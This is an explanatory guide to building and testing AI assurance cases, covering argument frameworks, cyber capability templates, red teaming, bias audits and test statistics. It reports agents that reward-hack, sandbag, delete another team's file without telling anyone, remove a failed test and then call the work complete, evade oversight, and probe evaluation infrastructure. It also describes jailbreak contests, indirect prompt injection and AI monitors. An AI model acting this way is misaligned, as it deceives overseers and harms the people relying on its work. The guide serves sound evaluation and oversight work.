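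Adelard allows authors to leave out the argument node when the approach is straightforward or the intended readers understand it well. Leaving it out is reasonable for a claim that a document exists or that someone ran a test, but risky for AI test results, because readers often think they understand what a score means when they do not.

### From a trained component to an ethical claim

Authors need not work out every decomposition from scratch. Researchers at York have published reusable arguments for machine learning, including a method called Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS). It takes developers through six stages, each with its own part of the argument:

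1. In *safety assurance scoping*, developers establish what the component does in the wider system and which safety requirements depend on it.
2. In *safety requirements assurance*, they turn those into requirements for the model and argue that meeting them would be enough.
3. In *data management*, they argue that the data are relevant, complete, balanced and accurate.
4. In *model learning*, they justify how they chose and trained the model.
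5. In *model verification*, they show that the trained model meets its requirements on data kept separate from training.
6. In *model deployment*, they show that it still does so as part of the real system.

*The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* illustrates the early stages with a satellite that detects wildfires. One hazard is that the emergency services miss a fire, so the system must identify 95% of the active fires that its instrument captures in the area of interest, locate each to within 200 metres and raise the alarm within three hours of its start. Another hazard is sending crews to fires that do not exist, so the system must produce no more false alarms than an existing service, which averages 52 a month. Developers can use these requirements to work out what the image-recognition model has to achieve, and readers can trace each number back to a hazard.

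The model learning stage can also change the model itself. The York researchers examined a system that had learned from patient records to recommend treatment for sepsis. A sudden change in the dose of a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure, can seriously harm a patient. The system recommended a large change between consecutive doses in 35% of cases, compared with 3% for clinicians treating the same patients. The researchers retrained it with a penalty for large changes and with information about relative dose changes, and the share fell to 8%. This is good evidence that a developer can trace a clinical hazard to a training decision and reduce it. But 8% is still well above the clinicians' rate, so a case for using the system would need a further argument that the remaining large changes were acceptable.

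AMLAS covers only the component. BIG ("balanced, integrated and grounded") places it within a larger structure. The lowest level consists of arguments about models, either built for one purpose, as in AMLAS, or general-purpose. These support an argument that a whole system is safe enough throughout its life, both within and outside its intended operating context. One or more system arguments then support an ethical argument, whose top claim is that benefits, tolerable residual risks and tolerable limits on people's autonomy are fairly distributed among everyone affected.

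The upper levels can reveal problems that a component argument would not. For example, the referral tool might miss only 1.5% of urgent letters overall, but 6% of those from practices that write unusually short letters. If those practices serve the poorest districts, the ethical claim would be doubtful even though the model claim was true. An author who started with the ethical claim would have asked for results by practice.

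Ethical principles are hard to turn into requirements that engineers can test. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* acknowledges that few practical methods exist, and describes one for a robot that helps people dress at home. The robot's developers consult people from several disciplines to turn concerns such as privacy and dignity into explicit rules, then use software to check for conflicts between them. This can show whether the rules are consistent, but it is still up to the people affected to judge whether they are fair.

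### Types and patterns from CSIRO

The York methods give authors a structure to follow. Lee and colleagues, most of whom work at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, set out instead to catalogue the pieces from which authors build cases for AI systems. They sort claims into three families:

- Assertion-based claims state that a system is safe, either outright or compared with another system.
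- Constrained claims state that it is safe within certain limits, such as text-only input from authorised staff.
- Capability-limited claims state that it cannot do the harmful thing.

Lee and colleagues catalogue types of argument and evidence. An argument may show that several layers of protection work together, compare the system with another, estimate risk, explain the cause of a failure and its remedy, show that a system's capabilities are limited, or appeal to recognised standards. Evidence includes tests, benchmark comparisons, risk models, expert judgement, mathematical proofs, records of real use and studies of a model's internal workings. The categories overlap, and Lee and colleagues do not expect every item to fit only one. The catalogue is most useful as a prompt for finding gaps. For example, an author who claims that a system cannot do something, but has only benchmark comparisons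 as evidence, can use it to see that the case is incomplete.

Lee and colleagues also provide templates for stating each type of claim, argument and evidence, and combine them into four patterns for common problems. One is for systems whose hazards are discovered only during testing, one for comparing a system with existing practice when nobody knows the right answers, one for systems that keep changing, and one for decisions that depend on several numerical thresholds. Such help is needed because, in the 112 studies they reviewed, authors often claimed that a system was no worse than a baseline without establishing how good the baseline was, and at most 10% of the studies linked claims to monitoring after release.

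The pattern for tasks whose right answers are unknown was tested on a government pilot. Two officials normally score each supplier's tender independently and then discuss any differences. In the pilot, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, replaced one of them. The model received the tender and the scoring rules but was not trained on past decisions, because learning to imitate past reviewers would have inflated its agreement with them. The top claim was that the new process was at least as safe, fair and reliable as the old one.

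In trials on 200 synthetic tenders, pairs of human reviewers were inconsistent 3.0% of the time, compared with 2.8% for pairs of one human and the AI. Lee and colleagues concluded that the government could safely adopt the AI reviewer and recommended continued monitoring.

These results support a much weaker conclusion. A gap of 0.2 percentage points is less than half a case in 200, so it is no sign of improvement. Lee and colleagues defined the risk as the *difference* between the two rates and set a limit of 5%, but then checked the 2.8% rate itself against that limit. Both figures pass, but the tests differ. A 5% limit on the rate would let inconsistency rise from 3% to 5%, whereas a limit of five percentage points on the difference would let it rise to 8%.

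The case also lacks two warrants, one for assuming that synthetic tenders resemble real ones and one for inferring fairness from consistency. If the AI and the remaining official both favoured large suppliers, they would agree with each other and still treat small suppliers unfairly. The pilot does show the value of writing a case down in this form, because Lee and colleagues stated their claim, comparison and threshold explicitly enough for a reader to find these gaps in a few minutes.

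### Arguments about frontier models

Since developers of frontier models cannot assess each use separately, most have argued about dangerous capabilities instead, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. Goemans and colleagues state the three arguments from Clymer and colleagues' framework in a form that applies to any harmful act:

- *Inability:* the system could not do it, even without safeguards.
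- *Control:* the system cannot do it given the safeguards in place.
- *Trustworthiness:* the system could do it but will consistently behave well and not do so.

An inability argument can fail if someone uses better tools or further training to get more capability out of the model. A control argument fails if an attacker gets around the safeguards, and a trustworthiness argument fails if the model behaves worse in use than in tests. Clymer and colleagues also described a fourth argument, which relies on the judgement of AI advisers that have proved credible.

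Inability is the simplest of these arguments to make, and in 2024 developers mostly relied on it, explicitly or implicitly. Buhl and colleagues used it in their sketch of a frontier safety case, which divided the top claim into a series of capability "red lines" and argued that the model crossed none of them. Goemans and colleagues developed the argument in far more detail for cyberattacks.

### The cyber inability template

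Goemans and colleagues start from the claim that releasing the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk, and divide attacks into conventional and novel ones. Every attack is one or the other by definition, so the division needs no further evidence. Developers cannot test for attacks that nobody has thought of, so for novel attacks their template relies on monitoring after release, a procedure for revising the case and a plan for taking the model offline quickly.

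For conventional attacks, the developer writes *risk models*, each combining an attacker, a method and a target. In the worked example, a person with technical skills but no security expertise uses the AI to find and exploit flaws in critical national infrastructure. The claim is that the AI cannot give this person "uplift", which here means raising their performance to that of a cybersecurity apprentice or better.

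Goemans and colleagues recommend testing at least the easiest risk models, reasoning that an AI model that cannot help with basic attacks is unlikely to be dangerous elsewhere. This inference is plausible for people, who generally learn simple skills before hard ones, but weaker for AI models, whose abilities are known to be uneven.

Testing a model by attacking a real power grid would be unethical, so the next step replaces real attacks with *proxy tasks* that testers can run safely. The template uses two sets of "capture the flag" exercises, one for finding flaws and one for exploiting them. In each exercise, the solver must break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden string of characters, so scoring is automatic. The side-claim is that anyone who could carry out a real attack would also do well in the exercises. The developer supports it with expert opinion and with experiments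 that measure how non-experts and apprentices score without the AI. The developer also uses those scores to set the pass mark.

Testers can then let the model attempt the exercises alone, give it some human help, or recruit volunteers and see whether the AI improves their performance. Volunteer studies provide the most direct evidence of uplift, but they are expensive, and a paid participant may be less determined than a real criminal. Automated tests also matter, because an attacker with technical skills could build an agent on top of the model that does more than the model does in conversation.

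The lowest-level claim in the argument is one that evidence can support directly, such as that the model scored no higher than the apprentice baseline on the flaw-finding exercises. A low score is evidence of inability only if the testers got the model to perform as well as it can. Under the template, they should therefore keep improving the prompts, tools and extra training until further effort brings little gain. They should also provide evidence that the model was not *sandbagging*, or deliberately doing badly.

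The template is valuable because it connects a test score to a decision about release through steps that anyone can question. Goemans and colleagues list *defeaters*, specific doubts that would invalidate a step, such as a commercial incentive to choose tasks the model does badly. They assume some warrants without supporting them, including the claim that poor testing and sandbagging are the only important reasons a score might be too low. They present the template as a proof of concept. Feakins and colleagues object more broadly to assurance cases that begin only once a model exists.

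### What replaced inability after Astra

The template now describes an earlier stage of AI development, at least for the strongest models. A model reaches OpenAI's "Critical" level for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of all severity levels in many well-protected real systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems given only a general goal. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out this level for its forthcoming model Astra. The inability argument requires the developer to rule the capability out, so OpenAI could no longer make that argument for Astra.

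OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed on 1 September that Astra was the first model to meet the threshold. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a benchmark in which models develop attacks from known flaws. Because Astra might have seen the answers in training, OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome. While working on these, Astra also found two unreported flaws and used them in an attack. In expert-led tests, it broke out of a well-protected browser and took full control of an operating system from an ordinary user account.

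Evidence that a model can carry out an attack is much stronger than evidence that it cannot, because a single working attack proves the ability. An argument that a model lacks an ability may always need revising, so it is best for developers to prepare a replacement before they need one.

OpenAI had treated its models as "High" in cybersecurity, one level below "Critical", since February. Its *Preparedness Framework* bars it from releasing a High model until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. A Critical model also needs safeguards during development, even if OpenAI never intends to release it.

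The new argument separates the risk that people misuse Astra from the risk that Astra takes harmful actions nobody authorised. To limit misuse, OpenAI trains the model to refuse, uses automatic classifiers to detect abuse, investigates suspicious accounts afterwards, and restricts access to the most advanced capabilities. This is mainly a control argument. In tests with *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to defeat a model's refusals, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

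That is a large improvement, but refusal alone cannot support the claim. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker would be more likely than not to succeed within eight attempts. The argument therefore depends on the other layers catching attempts that the model fails to refuse. Its warrant resembles the one for the hospital's nurse, because a request disguised well enough to get past the model may also get past the classifier.

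OpenAI relies on both trustworthiness and control to prevent unauthorised actions. It gave models very hard or impossible security tasks, with the tempting shortcut of attacking the surrounding infrastructure instead of solving the task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried this in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. OpenAI also added monitors that read the model's reasoning and actions and stop anything that looks unauthorised. It judged that together these measures were sufficient for release.

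A model that is unable to carry out attacks needs no monitoring, but safeguards such as Astra's monitors may interrupt legitimate work. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that even tasks unrelated to cybersecurity may slow down or stop. A case built on safeguards therefore needs evidence that they will stay in place when customers complain about them.

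Inability arguments remain useful for weaker models and for harms a model is still far from being able to cause. Developers who use one should state how far below the threshold the model scored and which result would make them switch to an argument based on safeguards.

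## Choosing an assessment technique for each kind of claim

An evaluator should settle the claim before choosing a technique to test it. Many organisations instead start with a benchmark score, or a test they know how to run, and claim more than it supports. An evaluator can catch this by asking what would make the claim false and whether the technique could have revealed it. For example, a test on last year's referral letters can reveal that the tool misses urgent ones, but not that the nurse has begun to rush through letters the tool didn't flag. A good result is therefore no evidence that the nurse still reads those letters carefully.

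### Agreed criteria and open questions

In *Types of assurance in AI and the role of standards* (2021), the UK government's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI) drew a distinction that helps with the choice. *Compliance assurance* means comparing a system with existing standards, and CDEI's examples are compliance audits, certification and mathematical proof. *Risk assurance* means asking an open-ended question about how the system works, and CDEI's examples are impact assessments, bias audits and red teaming.

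Confusing impact assessments with compliance audits wastes effort or gives false comfort. CDEI observes that people sometimes call for impact assessments in place of compliance checks, which makes common problems complex and burdensome to deal with. Others expect too much of audits. An auditor can confirm that a supplier followed the rules, but is unlikely to find a harm that the people who wrote the rules did not foresee.

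Some claims in an assurance case can be checked against a criterion agreed in advance. "The tool misses at most 2% of urgent letters" is one, once the consultants have defined "urgent". Other claims, such as "The tool does not damage patients' trust in their doctors", have no agreed criterion, so somebody has to judge them. Authors can often rewrite such a claim to include a criterion, as the hospital did when it turned a general worry about harm into a limit of 10 delayed referrals a year. Anyone can check the new claim, but it covers only delayed referrals.

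The UK government's *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024) describes a similar range, from qualitative methods for uncertain or subjective matters to quantitative ones for objectively measurable properties. It recommends combining techniques, with a more robust combination for high-risk uses. CDEI adds that independent third parties are essential for compliance assurance but optional for risk assurance. Making them optional for risk assurance is doubtful when a supplier assesses a product it wants to sell, because risk assurance relies more on judgement, which leaves more room than measurement for a convenient answer.

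### The UK portfolio of techniques

The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) first published its *Portfolio of AI assurance techniques* in June 2023. The portfolio collects case studies from organisations that have used such techniques. It defines eight techniques and maps them, and a ninth category for other ongoing testing, to seven stages of a system's life: scoping, data gathering and preparation, modelling and design, development, deployment, live operation and monitoring, and retirement.

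| Technique | What it does | Stages |
|---|---|---|
| Impact assessment | Anticipates effects on equality, human rights, the environment and other matters | Scoping to live operation |
| Impact evaluation | Examines such effects once the system is in use | Live operation and retirement |
| Bias audit | Looks for unfair bias in input data, decisions or classifications | Development to live operation |
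| Compliance audit | Reviews whether a company follows its own policies and outside rules | All seven |
| Certification | Provides an independent body's word that a product, organisation or person meets objective standards | Data gathering to live operation |
| Conformity assessment | Checks, before a product reaches the market, that it meets the expectations specified for it | Modelling to live operation |
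| Performance testing | Measures performance against set requirements or benchmarks | Modelling to live operation |
| Formal verification | Establishes mathematically whether a system satisfies its requirements | Modelling to live operation |
| Other ongoing testing | No definition | All seven |

The mapping is useful for planning because it shows, for instance, that an impact assessment can begin before anyone has collected data, while an impact evaluation cannot begin until people are using the system. Oddly, the mapping has no bias audits at the stage when developers gather input data, even though DSIT's definition of a bias audit includes bias in that data.

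The categories also overlap, since a conformity assessment may include performance tests and certification. More importantly, the portfolio covers when to use each technique but not which claims it can support. Red teaming and tests for dangerous capabilities have no entries of their own, so a buyer could use all eight techniques and still have no evidence of how the system behaves under attack.

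### Task performance

To measure task performance, evaluators give the system a sample of inputs with known answers and count the errors that matter. A benchmark uses the same inputs for every system, so it is a cheap way to compare products and draw up a shortlist. A performance test for a buyer checks one system against a requirement set in advance, preferably on the buyer's own data. Only a performance test gives direct evidence for the hospital's claim about missed letters, because it uses the hospital's own letters, definition of "urgent" and limit.

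One measure is rarely enough. A tool that flagged every letter would miss no urgent ones but would be useless, so the hospital also needs a limit on false flags. In the illustrative figures, 38,400 of the 40,000 letters a year are not urgent. If the tool wrongly flagged 5% of those 38,400, staff would get 1,920 false flags a year, more than the 1,600 urgent letters.

Scoring is harder for *agents*, AI systems that use software tools to carry out a task in many steps. Testers usually check only whether the agent reached the right end state, which it may have done in a way they did not intend. NIST, the US standards institute, uses the term *solution contamination* for cases where an agent solves a task with information it would not have in the realistic setting. The score then partly measures how well the agent finds leaked answers. Evaluators can look for this by reading the records of the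 runs, though NIST warns that its own counts show what its review tool detected and are not absolute claims about any model.

A good performance result shows that the system did well on inputs like those in the sample. How well it predicts performance on later inputs depends on statistics and on how the testers drew the sample. The result doesn't measure how the system performs when an attacker chooses inputs to cause errors, and an average can hide poor results for one group of people.

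### Prohibited behaviour

Performance tests seldom give a system much reason to misbehave. In a *behavioural scenario test*, evaluators create a situation where the system has the opportunity, and often an incentive, to do something prohibited. They run the scenario repeatedly and record how often the system does it.

The AI security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, in December 2026. It includes a test of this kind for *reward hacking*, or cheating, in which an agent satisfies a task's checks while violating its purpose. Gray Swan wrote 25 scenarios and ran 20 models on them. It keeps the test items private so that they stay out of training data. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports that the scenarios span 11 environments and that Gray Swan repeated each variant five times. In one run,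 an agent that had to free up space in a shared store of software builds deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, and did not report it.

The published rate is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over the 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, at 0.8%, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash the highest, at 62.8%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1% of runs, with an uncertainty range of 1.2% to 7.8%. Small differences between models therefore mean little, but the gap between the lowest and highest rates is far too large to be due to chance.

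These results support the claim that Astra takes prohibited shortcuts much less often than Gemini 3.8 Flash in situations like Gray Swan's. They don't show that Astra will cheat in 0.8% of a company's own tasks, because Gray Swan chose scenarios where cheating was possible and the company's work will offer different opportunities to cheat. A model that cheated every time in one scenario and never in the other 24 would have an average rate of 4%, but a buyer whose work resembled that one scenario would see far more cheating. Buyers should therefore look at the separate results for each environment, which Gray Swan publishes.

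The cheating rates also do not show how well a model resists attackers. Google's newest Gemini models cheated in 8.0% to 19.5% of runs but were among the most resistant in Gray Swan's tests of *indirect prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads.

Evaluators also need a reliable way to recognise cheating, which both people and language models acting as judges may miss. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) builds shortcuts into a set of coding and computer tasks so that software can detect when an agent takes one. This makes the count automatic and reliable for those shortcuts, but an agent that finds a different one may still go unnoticed.

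Records of real use complement scenarios well. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real sessions in which people used AI agents to write software. About 2% contained a severe case of an agent misrepresenting its success, and about 2% contained a severe case of an agent evading oversight. One agent removed a test that it had failed to convert to a new format, then reported the conversion as complete. These figures are not comparable with Gray Swan's because the tasks and the definitions of misconduct differ, but they show that such behaviour happens outside artificial tests. However, this evidence becomes available only after people have started to rely on the agent.

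### Proof instead of sampling

Developers can rule out a few prohibited behaviours by proof. In *formal verification*, they write a requirement as a mathematical statement and prove that a program satisfies it for every possible input. Another program, called a proof checker, confirms each step. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, expects AI to make the method much cheaper, because language models can write the proofs and their mistakes do little harm. The checker rejects an invalid proof and the model has to try again. Since the checker is a small, verified program, it is very unlikely to accept a false one.

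A proof checker cannot determine whether the statement was the right one to prove. Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* describes how the company used Anthropic's model to verify the mathematics behind its VEIL system. The verification took one to two times as long as writing the paper about VEIL and exposed a bug. But a mistake in the trusted base, the part that the checker accepts without checking, made one theorem weaker than intended, so people still have to read that part carefully.

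Nobody can prove that the referral tool flags urgent letters, because nobody can write "urgent" as a mathematical statement about text. Proof is more promising for the software around the model. If the tool writes summaries, the supplier could prove that each request to the model contains text from only one patient's file. That would remove the most obvious way for one patient's details to end up in another's summary, but it would not help if a family doctor's practice had put a page in the wrong file.

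### Lack of capability

For an inability claim, testers have to get the best performance they can out of a model, which evaluators call *elicitation*. They can improve the prompts, tools and training, as in the cyber inability template, and may also use a version of the model that hasn't been trained to refuse. They should also allow many attempts. If a model succeeds in 10% of independent attempts at a task, a single attempt will probably fail, but there is an 88% chance of at least one success in 20 attempts.

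Refusals don't support an inability claim. The claim has good support if the model stays far below the danger level after testers have tried hard to draw out the capability, at least until someone finds a better way to do so.

Cheating also complicates these tests. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions and audited each of the 1,518 runs. When the instructions didn't prohibit cheating, the models passed 41.5% of the tasks on average but solved only 26.1% without cheating. Some looked up published solutions, and others read the answers from the test system's files. Under the strictest instructions, the share of runs with cheating fell from 33.0% to 8.5%, but eight models still passed some tasks by cheating.

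A pass therefore does not show that a model has the skill the task was meant to measure. A model that looked up an answer might also have been able to work it out, so the corrected score of 26.1% is best read as a minimum. Evaluators should exclude passes that involved cheating when claiming that a model has a skill. Before claiming that it lacks the skill, they should treat those tasks as unresolved and rerun them with the shortcut closed. Correcting scores requires extra caution in cybersecurity, because breaking into the test system is itself a kind of hacking.

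Audits of this kind can also miss problems. AISI uses a language model to read the records of its cyber tests and label cheating. It compared the labels with cases that people had identified, and treats the resulting cheating rates as lower bounds because the model may miss some cases.

### Resistance to attack

A scenario test uses situations fixed in advance, but an attacker watches what the system does and tries something else. Red teams, human or automated, adapt in the same way.

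Gray Swan runs public contests of this kind. In a contest held with AISI in spring 2025, participants tried to make 22 language models perform any of 44 harmful actions, and Gray Swan (2025) reported 62,000 successful attacks in 1.8 million attempts. In another contest, in November 2026, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages to 26 models and bypassed the safeguards 157,308 times (2.8% of attempts). Of the participants, 1,179 succeeded at least once. Success rates for individual models ranged from 0.3% to 11.4%.

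The differences between models are useful to a buyer, but even the best result refutes a claim that nobody can break the model. If participants had divided their messages equally among the 26 models, a rate of 0.3% would have meant more than 600 successful attacks. When one successful attack is enough to cause the harm, the number of successes matters more than the rate. The rate also does not predict how often real attacks will succeed, because it depends on the participants' skill and patience. For the same reason, the drop from 3.4% in 2025 to 2.8% does not show that models became safer.

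A red team that finds nothing provides negative evidence, which is only as good as the team's skill and motivation. Its report should also record how long the attackers had and what they knew about the system. Automation can make the search more thorough. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes an automated system for attacking the filters that block help with biological weapons. The company compared this system with the *bug bounties* it ran between April and September 2026, which paid outsiders for the weaknesses they found. In October it declared that it had met its goal of matching or exceeding what all the human participants had found together. An automated system can repeat its attacks after every change to the filters, which would be expensive with human contestants. Outsiders remain valuable because a company that builds both the attack and the defence may overlook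 the same things in each.

### Fair treatment of groups

The two main ways to carry out a *bias audit* are to change a single characteristic and see whether the result changes, and to compare error rates between groups on real cases. CDEI cites a classic experiment of the first kind, in which researchers submit two equally qualified CVs, one under a white British name and the other under a South Asian name. Any consistent difference in the responses must come from the name.

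The choice depends on whether the characteristic is relevant to the decision. Swapping the patient's name in a referral letter is a fair test, because the name does not affect medical urgency. The same symptoms may be more alarming at 75 than at 25, so instead of swapping ages, the hospital should compare the tool's miss rates for older and younger patients, using the consultants' labels as the reference.

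The hospital also has to decide what "fair" means. If half the letters are about older patients, and 6% of those are urgent compared with 2% for younger patients, a tool that flagged 4% of the letters in each group would treat the groups equally in one sense. But it would miss at least a third of the urgent letters about older patients. The hospital's claim is about equal miss rates, so it cannot define fairness as flagging the same share of each group's letters. CDEI doubts that any single concept of fairness will be accepted everywhere. The UK government's guidance accordingly lists standards for defining bias, measuring it and deciding how much is acceptable. Once an organisation has made these choices, what CDEI classed as risk assurance becomes largely a matter of comparing results with a criterion.

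Bias audits need more data than people expect. With the same illustrative shares, a random sample of 1,000 urgent letters would contain about 750 for older patients and 250 for younger ones. If 8 of the 12 misses were among older patients and 4 among younger ones, the miss rates would be 1.1% and 1.6%. With two fewer misses, the younger patients would have the lower rate. A good overall result is therefore weak evidence of fairness, and the hospital would need a larger sample, especially of letters for younger patients.

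### Effects on people and institutions

An *impact assessment* is an organised attempt to foresee how a system will affect people. The assessors list the groups affected, ask how the system might help or harm each one, and propose measures against the harms. The assessment is mainly useful for finding claims that the case has left out. At the hospital, a receptionist might point out that patients with unflagged letters will telephone more often, which could delay the handling of new referrals, an effect that no test on letters would have revealed.

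Even a thorough impact assessment is a forecast. Only an *impact evaluation*, which measures effects once the system is in use, can show whether the tool delays more than 10 urgent referrals a year. The hospital's record of delays from before the tool was introduced may not be a fair comparison. If that record covered the winter and the evaluation took place in summer, a drop in delays caused by the quieter season might be attributed to the tool. It would be better to introduce the tool in half the clinics first and compare the two halves over the same season.

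The tool may harm patients while the hospital collects this evidence. Small field trials, with staff ready to step in, can reduce that risk before the tool goes into full use.

### Soundness of process

A *compliance audit* suits claims about how people did their work. The auditor compares records with the rules or policies that should have governed the work. For the hospital's claim about separate test letters, those records include the contract and the access logs. A clean result shows that the supplier followed the procedure, as far as the records can be trusted, but not that the procedure was good enough.

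*Certification* is a statement by an independent body that a product, organisation or person meets a published standard, and *accreditation* confirms that such bodies are competent. Both save buyers from repeating the same checks. But a certificate covers only what is in the standard, so a supplier certified as well managed can still sell a tool that misses too many letters.

A technical test can sometimes support a process claim. If the hospital tests the tool on letters written after the supplier froze the model version, the supplier cannot have trained that version on them, whatever the access logs show.

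### What interpretability can add

All the tests so far examine what a system does, but *interpretability* research examines what happens inside a model, where each input produces long lists of numbers called activations. This research may help to show why a model behaved well in a test, and so whether it is likely to behave well elsewhere.

One method is to train a *probe*, a simple classifier that detects a particular pattern in the activations. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports a clear internal signal that accompanies cheating, and probes that detect it quickly enough to monitor agents as they work. Another method translates activations into ordinary language. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one model to describe an activation in words and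 a second to reconstruct the activation from the description. A more accurate reconstruction implies that the description carried more information.

Researchers at Anthropic used these descriptions to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. They found cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. This matters for an assurance case because a model that recognises a test may behave differently in use. Reading only the model's output could not have revealed these cases.

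The descriptions can also mislead, because training rewards accurate reconstruction and does not directly reward descriptions that are faithful or easy to understand. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore confirmed their findings with independent methods. Two interpretability teams have also changed their broader goals. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Smith, December 2025) described how Google DeepMind's team had turned from fully reverse-engineering models to solving practical problems. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) announced a similar change at Anthropic a year later.

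Lindsey considers the work pressing because newer models can do more of their thinking without writing it down, so monitors that read their written reasoning may catch less. Anthropic already runs monitors based on interpretability, but its team does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary defence. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) states that many monitoring techniques in general are new and that their effectiveness and limits are poorly understood.

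For now, interpretability is more useful for finding flaws in a case than for supporting its main claims. A probe that indicates a model suspected it was being tested gives evaluators a specific doubt to investigate, but if the probe finds nothing, the model may not have suspected a test or the probe may have missed it. Many buyers cannot use these methods because they use the model over the internet, without access to its activations.

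### Matching techniques to the referral tool

| Kind of claim | Main technique | Supporting technique | Common mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task performance | Performance test on the buyer's own data | Benchmarks, and a review of how the system reached its answers | Treating a benchmark score as the error rate in use |
| Prohibited behaviour | Scenario tests, or formal verification where the rule is exact | Records of real use, and interpretability | Treating a high task score as evidence of good conduct |
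| Lack of capability | Capability tests with strong elicitation | Audit of the runs for cheating or deliberate failure | Treating refusals as inability |
| Resistance to attack | Red teaming | Inspection of permissions and access controls | Relying on tests in which nobody was attacking |
| Fair treatment of groups | Bias audit | Impact assessment with the groups concerned | Inferring fairness from a good average |
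| Effects on people and institutions | Impact evaluation | Impact assessment and field trials beforehand | Treating a forecast, or a model's test score, as a measured effect |
| Soundness of process | Compliance audit | Certification, and tests on new data | Treating a certificate as proof that the product works |

Suppose the supplier sends the hospital the tool's high score on a set of medical exam questions and a certificate for the supplier's quality management. The score is evidence of medical knowledge, and the certificate is evidence about how the supplier runs its business. The hospital can't use either to work out how many urgent letters the tool will miss, so it should test the tool on its own letters.

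Most of the hospital's effort should go to that test and the nurse's trial, because the limit of 10 delays depends on them. A pilot in half the clinics comes next, to measure the delays directly. The fairness claim needs additional urgent letters about younger patients, which consultants can label along with the main sample.

The other claims need less work. A red team of two people with some knowledge of language models could spend a few days hiding instructions in letters, for example in white text on a white background. If any of the instructions work, the supplier can change how the software extracts text and the red team can try again. The hospital can avoid the claim about mixing up patients' details by limiting the tool's output to "flag" or "don't flag".

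The inability claim is the hardest to support. The hospital wanted to claim that the underlying model could not carry out a cyberattack on its network. The hospital lacks the experts and model access needed for strong elicitation, and if the supplier uses one of the most capable models, the claim may be false. The hospital should instead claim that the tool has no means of reaching other systems on the network. The hospital's own security staff can check this by inspecting the tool's permissions and trying to make connections from the machine it runs on.

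## Reasoning from test results to behaviour in use

The hospital's argument moves from a test on last year's letters to a claim about next year's. Any case that relies on testing makes a similar move, and it works only if five things are true:

- The test measures the property in the claim.
- The result is unlikely to be luck.
- The test inputs resemble those in real use.
- The tested system is the one that people will use.
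- The system behaves the same way when nobody is testing it.

The inference fails if even one item is false. For example, the hospital could estimate a miss rate very precisely from 10,000 test letters, but the estimate would be of little use if the letters came from a different kind of clinic.

### What the test measures

*Construct validity* is the degree to which a test measures what people use it to measure. *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2022) recommends checking it by writing two claims, one about "something measured" and one about "something useful", and justifying the step between them.

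During the Second World War, the US Army Air Force wanted to know where extra armour would save the most planes. Damaged planes that had returned from combat had 1.73 bullet holes per square foot in the fuselage, 1.55 in the fuel system and 1.11 in the engine. These counts left out the planes that didn't return. If enemy fire hit all parts about equally, the engines had fewer holes because planes hit there often failed to return, so the engine needed the armour most, even though the fuselage had the most holes.

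The hospital measures how often the tool agrees with its consultants about which letters are urgent, but its goal is to see patients quickly if waiting would harm them. It can check whether agreement with the consultants serves that goal by using its own records, which show what illness each of last year's patients turned out to have. If the consultants labelled many seriously ill patients' letters as routine, a tool could match the labels perfectly and still leave those patients waiting.

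The scoring method also needs checking. Testers often use a language model, called a judge, to grade an AI agent's recorded steps. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which rewording the grading instructions without altering their meaning changed the judges' verdicts. In other research, changing an agent's written reasoning but not its actions raised the judges' false-positive rate by up to 90%, so such judges are partly grading how well the agent explains itself. Richard and colleagues consider them better suited to exploration than to certification.

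A faulty test may not measure the skill it was designed to measure. AISI once ran a cyber evaluation that was impossible to solve because of a set-up mistake. The model tried so persistently to cheat that it ran code on an outside service in an attempt to reach AISI's evaluation infrastructure. No model could have solved the task honestly, so a score of zero would not have been evidence that this one lacked the skill.

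### How firm the result is

Suppose a tool misses a fraction *p* of urgent letters. The chance that it gets *n* independent test letters right is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%. With no failures, it is:

1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For more than about 30 tests, this is close to 3/*n*. A bound of 2% needs 149 tests with no failures, and a bound of 0.1% needs 2,995.

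A larger test can also allow some failures. The table shows how many urgent letters the hospital would need for a 2% bound, and the chance that a good tool, with a true miss rate of 1%, would pass.

| Misses allowed | Urgent letters needed | Chance that the good tool passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 149 | 22% |
| 1 | 236 | 32% |
| 2 | 313 | 39% |
| 6 | 590 | 62% |
| 12 | 969 | 82% |

A small test takes little work, but it would reject the good tool more often than not. In the hospital's illustrative test, the tool missed 12 of 1,000 letters, which gives an upper bound of 1.94% on its miss rate, and one more miss would have pushed that bound above 2%.

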